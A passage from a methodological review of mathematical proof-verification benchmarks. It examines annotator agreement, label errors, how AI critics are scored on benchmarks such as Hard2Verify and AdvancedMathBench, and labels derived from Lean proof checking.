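These figures exclude the roughly 30% of solutions that the team discarded, mostly because no three of the five annotators agreed. The first three annotators agreed on only about 46% of all solutions, including the discarded ones. Discarding these solutions makes the remaining labels more reliable but also removes many of the errors that are hardest to locate.

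Agreement is lower on flawed solutions partly because people who find an error have several steps to choose from, while everyone who finds no error answers −1.

### Errors that several annotators miss

Annotators who overlook an error also answer −1 (no error), so when several miss the same error, they appear to agree. Suppose each expert has a 40% chance of finding an error. Under the ProcessBench rule, three of up to five experts would agree on −1 about 68% of the time, even if everyone who found the error placed it at the same step. If they placed it at different steps, −1 would be even more likely than any single step to become the agreed label.

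That calculation assumes that experts err independently. In practice they often have similar training and use the same reference solution, so they may skim the same familiar argument or forget the same condition of a theorem. Agreement rates can't reveal this. When two judges give opposite verdicts, exactly one is wrong, so a judge's average error rate is:

error rate = half the disagreement rate + the share of proofs on which both are wrong

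In the Open Proof Corpus, the two judges agree on 90.4% of proofs and disagree on 9.6%, half of which is 4.8%. If they err independently, they are both wrong on about 0.3% of proofs, and adding this to 4.8% gives the estimated error rate of 5% for each judge. If they were both wrong on 5% of proofs, each would have an error rate of 9.8%, and they would still agree on 90.4% of proofs.

The mistakes also seem concentrated among the proofs labelled correct. When Dekoninck and colleagues reviewed the disagreements, they found that most came from errors a judge had overlooked, which clearer instructions could not have prevented. If all the disagreements did, a single judge would pass a flawed proof in at least 4.8% of cases. Since 43% of the corpus is labelled correct, at least 11% of those labels would be wrong, more than double the 5% figure.

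An adjudicator who sees only disagreements can't correct mistakes that all the annotators share. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical text, also sent adjudicators cases in which a model had flagged an error but every annotator had found none, so that they could overturn unanimous labels. Judged only against labels on which all the annotators agreed, the model's precision was 2%, so 98% of its flags counted as false alarms. The study notes that without adjudication, the model could have seemed useless. Individual annotators had low recall, missing many of the errors that adjudication confirmed.

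A team can measure how many errors annotators miss, even those they all miss, by seeding the normal work with proofs that contain known errors, without telling the annotators which they are. If an annotator catches 17 of 20 seeded errors, the estimated detection rate is 85%, with a 95% range of about 64% to 95%. Seeding valid proofs as well would show how often the annotator objects to sound work. At Hard2Verify's pace, 20 extra proofs would take each annotator about 30 hours. Seeded errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the result is only a rough guide to the accuracy of the real labels.

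Zheng and colleagues instead required annotators to pass an exam before labeling. The exam excludes people who lack the necessary knowledge, but it doesn't measure how carefully annotators still read after a hundred solutions.

### Help from AI models

Pandit and colleagues allowed annotators to use language models "strictly as assistive aids". A model can explain an unfamiliar theorem or suggest a counterexample that the annotator can check, but its mistakes can also enter the labels. If an annotator asks GPT-5 about step 7 and both miss the flaw, the step may be labelled correct. That would favour GPT-5 if it were later tested as a critic on the same benchmark.

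Two annotators who get the same help may also agree more often without being more accurate. Ma and colleagues' experts graded proofs using marking schemes written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also written a third of the proofs. Experts judged about 85% of the schemes to be reasonable and of high quality. The team told graders to treat a scheme as a reference rather than a rigid checklist, but if a scheme undervalued a step, both graders might still have made the same mistake.

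Dekoninck and colleagues tested whether AI help biased their judges' grading. After the judges had graded several hundred proofs, the team started showing them summaries by o4-mini that pointed out possible gaps but gave no verdict. The judges said this made them faster and better at finding errors. The team compared how often o4-mini's own verdicts matched the judges' before and after the change, found no significant difference, and concluded that the summaries had introduced no bias.

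The test makes a large shift towards o4-mini's verdicts unlikely, but it could easily miss a smaller one. If o4-mini had matched the judges on 85% of 300 earlier proofs, the margin of error on that figure alone would be about 4 points. The comparison is also less reliable because, over the same period, the team adjusted the mix of problems daily and replaced one of the models writing the proofs. Opposite effects could also cancel out, for example if a judge adopted some of o4-mini's false objections but also read more carefully and caught errors that o4-mini missed.

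Comparing verdicts also can't show whether the summaries affected where judges located an error. A judge might reject a proof because of a minor gap the summary mentioned and never notice the fatal error two steps later. A better test would give judges summaries for a random half of the proofs, then have other experts label every proof without summaries. The team did withhold the summaries in experiments where a model chose the best of several proofs, to avoid compounding any bias.

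In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 label a set of university-level proofs, and used the set only to test weaker models. This restriction is sensible because a critic stronger than GPT-5 would be marked wrong when it correctly disagreed with GPT-5's mistaken labels.

### How wrong labels limit a critic's score

Hard2Verify has 42 responses labelled valid. Suppose 4 of them contain an undetected error. A perfect critic would reject those 4 and accept the other 38, so its recorded acceptance rate would be 38/42, or 90.5%. Its balanced F1 could not exceed 95%, even if every other label were right.

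This could happen even with very careful annotators. In this example, 162 of the 200 responses are really flawed and the annotators caught 158 of them, or 97.5%. The 4 they missed matter so much because few responses are valid. If the annotators had instead wrongly rejected 4 valid responses, a perfect critic's recorded detection rate would be 154/158, or 97.5%.

Less perceptive critics can score above the perfect critic's 90.5%, because they get credit for missing the same errors as the annotators. Let h be the share of supposedly valid proofs that hide an error, a the critic's acceptance rate on truly valid proofs, and d its detection rate on the hidden errors. Then:

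recorded acceptance rate = (1 − h) × a + h × (1 − d)

If h, the share of proofs labeled valid that contain hidden errors, is 4/42, three critics that each accept 95% of truly valid proofs can have different recorded acceptance rates. The rate is 95.5% for a critic that finds none of the hidden errors, 90.7% for one that finds half of them, and 86.0% for one that finds them all, so the best critic appears to be the worst.

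It is not possible to tell from the published Hard2Verify scores whether this has happened. GPT-5 accepted 36 of the 42 responses and o4-mini accepted 41. GPT-5 may have been too strict, or it may have found errors that the annotators and o4-mini missed. Someone has to read the disputed proofs to find out.

### Re-examining disputed labels

Reading only the disputed proofs is an efficient way to find wrong labels. Suppose 30 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a critic disputes 90% of the wrong labels and 10% of the right ones. That makes 27 + 97 = 124 disputes. An expert who read those 124 proofs could find 27 of the 30 wrong labels. About 22% of the disputed labels would be wrong, compared with 3% of the whole set.

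For the same reason, a benchmark of items that models get wrong will contain unusually many bad labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined this in image recognition. Human reviewers found that 41% of the labels were wrong in a sample from ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that models tend to misclassify. A team that kept only the proofs on which current critics fail would run the same risk.

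Huang and colleagues reviewed disputed labels for olympiad proofs. Their method checks a proof several times, in smaller parts each time, and rejects it if any check finds an error. They applied it to the expert-graded solutions from Luong and colleagues, counting only those with full marks as valid. They then read some of the full-mark solutions that each critic had rejected.

| Critic | Rejections reviewed | Critical error or serious gap | Minor error | Unfounded objection |
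|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The team concludes that such benchmarks are no longer reliable for the strongest models. The table shows that some full-mark proofs contain serious errors, but not how many, because the team did not review the full-mark proofs that the critics accepted. The reviewers were also judging objections from their own method, which looks better whenever they uphold one.

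Other evidence suggests more caution about siding with the critic. Kong and colleagues found that nearly all of GPT-5.5's rejections of proofs that experts had passed were too strict, perhaps because the annotators had already looked for minor errors as well as fatal ones.

An objection is more convincing if it comes up in several checks. Fang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna review each solution eight times. Experts found a substantive error in 30% of the solutions that drew an objection in only one review, and in 96% of those that drew one in all eight. One model may repeat its own mistakes across runs, so agreement between models from different developers would probably be better evidence, especially if they flag the same step for the same reason. But different models can also share a habit, such as flagging the lack of a justification that specialists would omit.

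### Correcting labels without favouring a critic

Correcting only the wrong labels found through one critic's objections creates a problem. Suppose a benchmark has 100 proofs labelled valid, but 10 of them contain an error. Two equally good critics, A and B, each wrongly reject 5 of the 90 valid proofs and find 5 of the 10 errors, but they find different errors. The team reviews only the 10 proofs that A rejected, confirms 5 errors and relabels those proofs as flawed.

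| Labels | A's acceptance rate | B's acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90/100 (90.0%) | 90/100 (90.0%) |
| After reviewing only A's objections | 90/95 (94.7%) | 85/95 (89.5%) |
| After correcting all 10 hidden errors | 85/90 (94.4%) | 85/90 (94.4%) |

Every correction was right, yet A now appears 5 points better than B. A also gains on detection, because the benchmark now has 5 more flawed proofs, all of which A catches and B misses. Reviewing B's objections as well would fix this comparison, but a new critic that found errors neither A nor B had noticed would still be at a disadvantage.

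Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect reference test and give a further test only to patients whose results conflict. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* notes that this approach is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* also cites this approach as an example of how bias can arise when researchers establish the truth for only some patients.

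Two studies of mathematical reasoning also focused expert review on items that an automated method had flagged. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) checks whether formal statements match the mathematics they are meant to express. In one data set, experts confirmed real defects in 8 of the 12 statements that the study's own method had flagged. The corrected labels planned for release should be more accurate than the originals, but they may favour the method that found the defects. In Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, two experts reviewed every AI-written proof of Euclid's propositions that an AI judge had marked as wrong. Among the proofs it had accepted, they reviewed only a sample of those that took a different route from the human proof. Their review lowered the error count across three runs from 29 to 26, but they had little chance of finding errors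 that the judge had missed, which matters less for a study of style than for a benchmark.

The remedy is to review a mixed sample of disputed and undisputed labels without telling the reviewers which is which. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) did this for ImageNet, a large image collection. Experts examined 934 images that an algorithm had flagged and 1,000 that it had not, in random order within each category.

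Fang and colleagues used the same idea to check their automatic reviews of mathematical solutions. They chose 600 solutions, with 150 each from those passed by all eight reviews, by seven, by one to six, and by none. The experts did not see the reviews or which model had written the solution. Because the four groups were not equally common in the full set, the team recorded each solution's chance of selection and used it to weight the results.

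The experts found a substantive error in 7.5% of the solutions that all eight reviews had passed. These solutions made up 42.3% of the full set, so about 3% of all solutions had an error that none of the reviews had detected. The experts would have missed these errors if they had read only the disputed solutions.

Blind reviewers may overlook a subtle error that the critic found, because they do not see the critic's objection. To address this, a team could have reviewers record a verdict first and then read the strongest objection that any critic can make to the proof. If every proof in the sample came with an objection, including those the critics had accepted, reviewers could not tell from the presence of an objection which labels were in dispute.

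After changing labels, the team needs to rescore every critic on the new version, since scores from different versions are not comparable. Similarly, if the adjudicator finds that a problem is invalid, Fang and colleagues remove it for every model and recompute the affected scores.

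## Scoring critics against the labels

The same expert labels can support several tests, and a critic may do well on one and badly on another. Pandit and colleagues set three tasks on Hard2Verify:

- **Every step:** the critic marks each step right or wrong, and the score pools all 1,860 steps.
- **Whole response:** the critic accepts a response only if it has marked every step right. This uses the same answers as the step task.
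- **First error:** the critic names only the first wrong step, as in ProcessBench.

Suppose a response has nine steps, and the experts marked steps 0 to 3 right and steps 4 to 8 wrong. A critic that objects only to step 6 correctly rejects the response. It also accepts all four correct steps, but it catches only one of the five wrong ones and gets no credit for finding the first error, at step 4.

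| Task | GPT-5 acceptance rate | GPT-5 detection rate | GPT-5 balanced F1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8 | 83.1 |
| Whole response | 85.7% | 93.7% | 89.5 | 85.5 |
| First error | 78.6% | 62.7% | 69.7 | 52.5 |

GPT-5's detection rate is higher for whole responses than for steps because one objection anywhere in a flawed response counts as a detection. Its acceptance rate is lower for whole responses because one false alarm is enough to reject a valid response. If its false alarms had been independent, it would have accepted about 59% of valid nine-step responses. It accepted 86%, so the false alarms must have clustered, or fallen mostly in responses that also had a real error.

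The step score also gives more weight to some proofs than to others, because steps that carry an earlier error forward count as wrong too. The 158 flawed responses have about five wrong steps each, and an early mistake in a long proof can count a dozen times.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored a balanced F1 of 37.3 at finding the first error, which is poor but well above chance. A guesser that rejected half of all responses and picked one of nine steps at random would locate about 6% of the errors, for a balanced F1 of about 10. Pandit and colleagues conclude that process reward models do worse than chance at this task because they treat 50 as the score for random guessing, which ignores that a guesser also has to name the step.

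*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) instead reports precision and recall for wrong steps on the same data. By these measures, GPT-5's recall on the step task is 79%, and its precision is 91% because about 61 of its 675 objections were to correct steps.

### Asking for every label or for one index

When a critic labels every step, its labels also imply where the first error is. Pandit and colleagues compared these implied positions with the ones critics gave when asked directly for the index of the first error. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

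| Critic | Valid responses accepted, of 42 (index → all labels) | First errors located, of 158 (index → all labels) | Balanced F1 (index → all labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33 → 36 | 99 → 107 | 69.7 → 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 → 34 | 83 → 81 | 52.5 → 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 22 → 38 | 63 → 67 | 45.3 → 57.8 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 37 → 41 | 48 → 32 | 45.2 → 33.6 |

The team suggests that labelling each step makes a critic inspect the proof more closely, which helps strong models find errors. That fits GPT-5, which located eight more errors, but not Gemini 2.5 Pro, which located two fewer and improved only because it rejected fewer valid responses. Seed-OSS-36B became more lenient and missed 16 errors it had located before.

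These figures also account for most of the gap between GPT-5's scores of 89.5 and 69.7. With the same step labels, having to locate the error lowers the score by about 14 points. Switching to the prompt that asks for an index lowers it by another 6.

Pandit and colleagues advise choosing the better of two prompts for each critic. That choice should be based on proofs outside the benchmark, because picking the higher of two benchmark scores inflates the result.

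### Weak critics accept nearly everything

On the step task, most critics accept correct steps at similar rates and differ mainly in how many wrong ones they catch. GPT-5 accepted 94% of correct steps and caught 79% of wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B each accepted 98% of correct steps and caught 44%, 14% and 10% of wrong ones, respectively. When asked for the first error, Llama located 2 of 158, though it had a balanced F1 of 58.0 on the easier ProcessBench.

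Process reward models are an exception when scoring whole responses. Skywork-PRM-7B rejected 96% of flawed responses but accepted only 18% of valid ones, because a single step scoring below its threshold was enough to reject a response.

Pandit and colleagues observe that critics rank roughly in order of their ability to solve hard problems. Kong and colleagues tested this on 31 doctoral-level problems in AdvancedMathBench by comparing how well 11 models wrote proofs with how well they judged them. Proof-writing had a rank correlation of 0.78 with detection but −0.49 with acceptance, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Its correlation with balanced F1 was therefore only 0.21. Claude Opus 4.8 was among the best models at writing proofs, but it was a lenient critic, rejecting only 37.9% of the flawed proofs in the full set of 888.

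Many of the errors that critics miss are unjustified logical leaps, which appeared in 51 of the 112 flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted on AdvancedMathBench. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways critics miss such errors. In one of its olympiad-level cases, gpt-oss-120B repeated an invalid combination of inequalities from a proof and approved the proof. In another, it supplied the missing justification and accepted the proof as if the proof had included it.

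One of their remedies uses that second habit. They told the critic to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair was more than trivial. Together, 12 such prompts found 137 of 140 errors, while the strictest single prompt found 108. But these prompts also rejected up to 37% of valid proofs.

Longer reasoning helps too. On the step task, gpt-oss-120B's balanced F1 rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. A majority vote over up to 16 quick runs of gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference, because a vote can't recover an error that most runs miss. Kong and colleagues instead rejected a proof if any of eight runs of their trained critic rejected it. This raised detection on their 94 test proofs from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered acceptance by only 2 points.

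### Newer critics on the same proofs

In October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues reported scores for four newer commercial models, averaged over three runs. For Hard2Verify, they scored whole responses by balanced accuracy, the simple average of the acceptance and detection rates.

| Critic | Hard2Verify, balanced accuracy | ProcessBench, balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0 | 84.7 |
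| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 79.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1 | 84.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 84.5 |

ProcessBench no longer separates critics well. The team's small critic, trained on PRM800K, scored 83.0 on it, nearly matching the three Claude models and beating GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored 18 to 23 points below all four on Hard2Verify.

The Hard2Verify scores are more puzzling, because Pandit and colleagues reported 89.7 for GPT-5 a year earlier. It is unlikely that four much newer models are all worse at checking proofs, and there are several other possible explanations.

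Chance could account for part of the difference. Each valid response changes balanced accuracy by 1.2 points, so accepting three fewer valid responses than GPT-5 would account for Claude Fable 5.1's 3.7-point gap. The 95% margin of error on GPT-5's score is about 5.6 points. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report variation between runs of up to 1.4 points, but repeating runs on the same 200 responses does not reduce the uncertainty from having so few valid ones. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the 8.7-point gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.

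The prompt and answer format also changed. Pandit and colleagues defined a correct step and asked for written reasoning about each one before the verdicts. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave no definition and asked for labels alone, with the analysis confined to the model's thinking section. Such differences can have a large effect on scores. Qwen3-8B, an open model, scored 77.6 with the original set-up but 52.4 in the newer study before any extra training. Unreadable answers probably explain much of that drop, since they were counted as wrong in the newer study, and even after training the model gave them for 9% of the proofs. Commercial models are less likely to have this problem, and the team retried the Claude models' truncated answers.

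Studies of stronger models differ on how much prompts matter. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored a balanced F1 of 85.3 on the step task with the original Hard2Verify prompt and 83.9 with a new one. Naik and colleagues found a much larger effect on other sets of graded proofs, where a stricter step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, mainly because the model rejected valid proofs. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) found that prompts tuned for one benchmark did not transfer well to others, for example between ProcessBench and Hard2Verify.

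With the original prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 on the step task, almost the same as GPT-5's 85.8. This also suggests that a change of prompt does not fully explain why scores stopped rising.

The evaluations also differ in reasoning effort. Pandit and colleagues used each model's highest setting and allowed 32,000 tokens of output. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran the Claude models at high effort with 16,000 tokens, doubling the limit only for retries. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which adds its own instructions. Effort matters for this task, since GPT-5's step score was 12% higher at its highest setting than at its lowest.

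The remaining explanations concern the 42 valid responses. Some may contain errors that the annotators missed, and a critic that caught them would lose points. Newer critics may also be stricter than the annotators about routine omissions, as GPT-5.5 was on AdvancedMathBench. In either case, the acceptance rate would fall while the detection rate held steady or rose. The published averages don't show whether that happened. Claude Fable 5.1 could have scored 86.0 by catching every flawed response but accepting only 30 of the 42 valid ones, or by accepting 36, as GPT-5 did, and catching only 136 of the 158 flawed ones.

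Publishing each critic's verdict on each response would settle that point at no extra cost. Running the same critics several times each, at the same effort, with both prompts and both answer formats would isolate the effect of the set-up. The critics should include an open model such as gpt-oss-120B, whose weights will not change between studies. Experts could then reread the responses labelled valid that several new critics reject, mixed with others so that they don't know which are in dispute. If they find real errors, the labels are wrong, and if they find only routine omissions, the critics are too strict. Rereading 12 disputed responses would take about 30 hours at Hard2Verify's pace, plus the time for the others.

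Until someone does this, the scores are weak evidence that newer models are worse critics, but they suggest that Hard2Verify is now too small, and its labels perhaps too uncertain, to rank the best critics.

### The right step for a wrong reason

First-error scoring compares only step numbers and ignores the critic's explanation, so a critic can get full credit for a bad objection. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) found such cases on ProcessBench in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*. In one, the critic correctly named step 2 as the first error in a solution that miscounted handshakes, but it misunderstood the mistake, and its correction gave 22 handshakes when the answer was 12. In another, the critic named the right step in an argument about a triangle with perpendicular medians, but its feedback contradicted itself and missed the misuse of Pythagoras' theorem.

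Tang and colleagues therefore gave credit only if the critic also produced a corrected solution that reached the right answer. This catches objections like the one about handshakes, but it is an indirect test, because a capable model can solve the problem afresh without using its critique. In one of the team's examples, a critic reached the right answer after naming a different step from the one the annotator named. The test also needs a known answer, so it would not work for a proof.

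They also accepted an index one step either side of the label, because an error often spans two steps. In a problem about remainders, for example, the solution identified a false pattern in one step and applied it in the next, and either step could be called the error. Human annotators also disagree about which step to choose. In a pilot with 18 physics solutions, Yeadon and colleagues found that pairs of annotators chose the same step 43% of the time and were within one step of each other 64% of the time. The tolerance is fairer to critics that identified the error but gave an adjacent step, but it also makes a guess more likely to be right, since up to three steps count as correct.

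### Matching critiques to the experts' notes

A more direct approach is to compare the critic's explanation with the expert annotators' written comments, as Kong and colleagues did for AdvancedMathBench. They scored each critic once on its verdicts alone and once on whether both its verdicts and its reasons matched.

| Critic | Acceptance rate | Detection, verdict only | Detection, reasons matched | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, reasons matched |
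|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 54.4 | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 55.0 | 47.9 |

Across all 11 critics, balanced F1 fell by an average of 9.0 points when a critic's reasons also had to match the experts'. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest matched score, 65.1, but its 0.2-point lead over GPT-5.5 is far too small to be meaningful. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell the least. It rejected few flawed proofs, but its reasons for rejecting them usually agreed with the experts'.

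The matched score is generous to critics that correctly reject a flawed proof, even when their reasons are wrong. A critic gets full credit for such a rejection if it finds all the relevant errors without a serious false objection. It gets 0.75 if it finds the first fatal error but misses smaller ones or adds a few wrong objections, and 0.5 if it misses the fatal error. A critic that gave the same verdicts as GPT-5.5 but always for the wrong reason would therefore have a detection rate of about 37% and a balanced F1 of about 50, higher than gpt-oss-120b's actual score.

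This also makes the published rates hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 averaged about 0.75 credits for each flawed proof it rejected. It could have found the main error almost every time but missed minor ones, or it could have got half of its explanations completely right and the other half wrong. The share of flawed proofs in which it found the main error could be from about 37% to 73%. Publishing the number of proofs at each level of credit would remove the ambiguity.

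The model gpt-oss-120b scores each critique. It receives the problem, the proof, the critique and the expert's notes, with instructions to treat the notes as correct and not to judge the proof again. An objection matches the notes only if it concerns the same step, gives materially the same reason and is supported by the text of the proof. Matching is much easier than finding the error unaided, so a weak critic may still be a good matcher. Kong and colleagues found that the model agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time.

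That figure may overstate the matcher's reliability on the difficult cases. A critic gets 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for accepting a valid proof, so the matcher has to compare reasons only when a critic rejects a flawed proof. GPT-5.5 did this for about 35% of the set and Claude Opus 4.8 for about 18%. If the experts checked a similar mix and all their disagreements with the matcher were in those cases, the matcher would have been wrong on about 9% of the comparisons for GPT-5.5 and 18% for Claude Opus 4.8.

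The matcher, gpt-oss-120b, is also one of the critics being scored, but there is little sign that this inflated its score. Its matched detection rate was 32.0%, against 30.7% for Intern-S2-Preview-35B, whose verdicts were equally accurate. The 1.3-point gap could easily be chance, but using a matcher that is not one of the critics would remove this possible source of bias.

If a critic finds a real error that the expert overlooked, even a perfect matcher will count it as a false objection, because it can only compare the critique with the expert's notes. The risk is greater when a model writes the notes. Naik and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini describe the errors in 140 flawed proofs, inspected 15 of the descriptions themselves, and used gpt-oss-120B as the matcher. For two other critics, about 85% of the detected errors matched the descriptions. In the rest, the critic may have given a wrong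 reason or found a real error that GPT-5 Mini had left out.

Kong and colleagues also used their matcher to train a critic, rewarding it for explanations that agreed with the experts' notes. This critic detected 72.1% of the flawed proofs among the 94 in the test set, compared with 67.3% for a version rewarded only for correct verdicts. The difference is only two or three proofs, but it cannot come from the critic learning to write explanations that the matcher scores highly, because the comparison uses only verdicts.

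Researchers could test a matcher directly by writing critiques with known faults. Some would name the right step but give a plausible but wrong reason, while others would describe the real error but place it one step away. The share the matcher scores correctly would measure how well it handles the cases that depend on its judgement.

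## Labels from proof checkers, authors' corrections and planted errors

Expert labels depend on someone finding each error by reading, which takes hours per proof and sometimes fails. Researchers can instead have a computer check each step, collect mistakes that authors have corrected in their own papers, or put errors into correct work themselves. All three take less expert time, but they affect what a critic's score means.

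### How Lean labels a proof in prose

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues built LeanPRM from about 17,800 theorems that other researchers had already stated in Lean, mostly in algebra, inequalities and number theory. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then produced the labels as follows:

1. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, wrote a proof in numbered steps. Each step paired a sentence of ordinary mathematics with the Lean command that carried it out. The model had one attempt and never saw Lean's output, so it could not repair its mistakes. Nobody asked it to make any, so the errors are natural ones.
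2. Lean checked the commands in order. Because every sentence had its own command, a failure pointed to one sentence.
3. A second model read Lean's error message and judged whether the mathematics or only the code was at fault. If only the code was, the model could patch it once without changing the mathematics, and the team kept the proof only if it then passed. The model also discarded proofs in which the prose and the code differed in content.
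4. Steps before the first failure got the label "correct". The failing step and everything after it got "incorrect".

This gave 13,940 labelled proofs. The team removed duplicates, proofs that mentioned Lean or programming terms, and flawed proofs in which the failing step contained a phrase that revealed the error, such as "does not follow". This left 13,007 proofs, a few of which still contained giveaways. In one proof, the model had to find a number larger than an arbitrary N, proposed 1, and called this "the weak point of this attempted construction", so a critic could label that step without doing any mathematics.

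The second model had also sorted the failures into ten classes. Six were mathematical, such as a missing case or a false algebraic identity. The other four concerned the translation into Lean, such as citing a library result whose formal conditions did not hold. The team dropped every proof whose first failure was in one of those four classes, which left 10,634 proofs (6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect) with 152,005 step labels. At the pace of labeling in Hard2Verify, experts would have needed about 42,000 hours to label that many steps.

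About 75% of the collection's proofs from NuminaMath are incorrect, compared with 6% of those from Lean-Workbook, the other main source. A critic could therefore often guess whether a proof is correct by recognising the style of the problem. The team balanced correct and incorrect proofs within each source when training its own critics.

### Whether a failed Lean step means that the prose is wrong

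A failed Lean check often does not mean that the mathematics is wrong. In one discarded proof, the model had to show that if d divides n, then 2^d − 1 divides 2^n − 1. It correctly used the fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m, but its Lean command failed because it cited the library result in a form that the installed version did not accept.

Before dropping the four translation classes, the team ran two audits using Claude Opus 5 as a judge, without showing it the labels. In the first audit, the judge read whole proofs and gave usable answers for 99. It found an error in only 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found none in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect.

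In the second audit, the judge looked at single steps that Lean had flagged, 30 from each of six classes.

| Class of the first failure | Type | Flagged steps judged sound, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rewrite direction | Translation | 28 |
| Theorem misapplication | Translation | 26 |
| Other | Translation | 26 |
| Automation misuse | Translation | 23 |
| Unjustified assumption | Mathematical | 13 |
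| Invalid inequality bound | Mathematical | 13 |

The team dropped the translation classes because of these results. But the judge also accepted 26 of the 60 flagged steps in the two mathematical classes, which the team kept. According to the team, most of these steps were correct, but their Lean commands had failed for formal reasons and the second model had mistaken the failures for mathematical errors. If the same rate, 43%, held for all six mathematical classes, about 1,850 of the 4,264 incorrect proofs would have their first-error label on a sound step. This estimate is rough because the team audited only the two largest classes and the margin of error is about 13 percentage points.

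The judge, Claude Opus 5, could also be wrong. It is from the same family as the models that wrote the proofs, and it may accept the same bad arguments. It was also one of the critics that the team tested on LeanPRM-Bench, a held-out set of 100 correct and 100 incorrect proofs, and it matched the Lean-based labels on every step in 80.3% of them. Both the audit and this score measure only how often one model disagrees with those labels. A mathematician would have to read the disputed steps to determine whether the model or the label is right.

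Human experts did check Lean's verdicts in a related study. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates students' linear algebra proofs into Lean and gives them feedback. Among the steps it translated faithfully, the system rejected 40 (4%) of the 1,020 that experts considered correct. Wrong steps were much rarer, so about 30% of the steps it rejected were correct. Because a proof has many steps, the system wrongly reported an error in a larger share of proofs, 11 of the 56 that were fully correct. These error rates may not apply to LeanPRM, because this system used fast models to keep students from waiting and judged steps by the standards of one course.

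Translation can also hide an error. Guo and colleagues found that their system mistranslated 22 of the 117 wrong steps. In 12 of these, the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, and the translating model had corrected it to get the code to compile. LeanPRM largely avoids this problem because its model writes the prose and the code together, without seeing Lean's error messages.

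The evidence is better when a step passes, as the single dispute among 52 proofs suggests, but Lean has checked only the code. If a sentence gives no reason for its claim and one of Lean's automatic procedures finds the reason, the step passes, although a strict annotator might mark the sentence as a gap. The team's instructions limited the use of these procedures but did not ban them.

A failed Lean command is most convincing as evidence of an error when it tests exactly the claim in the proof sentence. In one LeanPRM-Bench proof, the model stated an algebraic identity with a wrong coefficient. Lean failed to prove the two sides equal, and all four commercial models in the study flagged the same step.

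*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) avoids translation by using proofs written in a lightly formal language that a program can check directly. The label then describes the text the critic reads, but that text is no longer ordinary mathematical prose. Some errors still don't belong to any single line, as when every line is valid but the proof ends with a different conclusion from the one it was supposed to reach.

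### The 26 proofs that four leading models mislabel

The four commercial models labelled every step correctly in between 71.7% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 80.3% (Claude Opus 5) of the LeanPRM-Bench proofs. In one run from each, all four mislabelled the same 26 of the 200 proofs. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected number of shared mislabelled proofs would have been less than one. Either the models share a weakness, or something is unusual about the labels.

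The labels for some of the 26 depend on a convention. One is the unfinished proof described earlier, whose error label is on a harmless final step. The team had trained a 4-billion-parameter critic at length on Lean-based labels that followed the same convention. It got 8 of the 26 exactly right, including the unfinished proof.

In another of the eight, the label itself is open to doubt. The problem is to prove that among any 1,985 different numbers with no prime factor above 25, there are four that multiply to a fourth power. The model's proof sorts the numbers by whether the exponent of each of the nine possible primes is odd or even. This gives 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns, and two numbers with the same pattern multiply to a perfect square. According to step 5, any n such numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs with matching patterns.

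Lean failed at step 5, so the label is 5. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say the written argument does not justify the count, but it appears to. If n is at most 512, the claim requires no pairs. If n is larger, two of the numbers must share a pattern. Setting those two aside leaves n − 2 numbers, which by induction contain at least (n − 514)/2 pairs. Adding the first pair gives at least (n − 512)/2.

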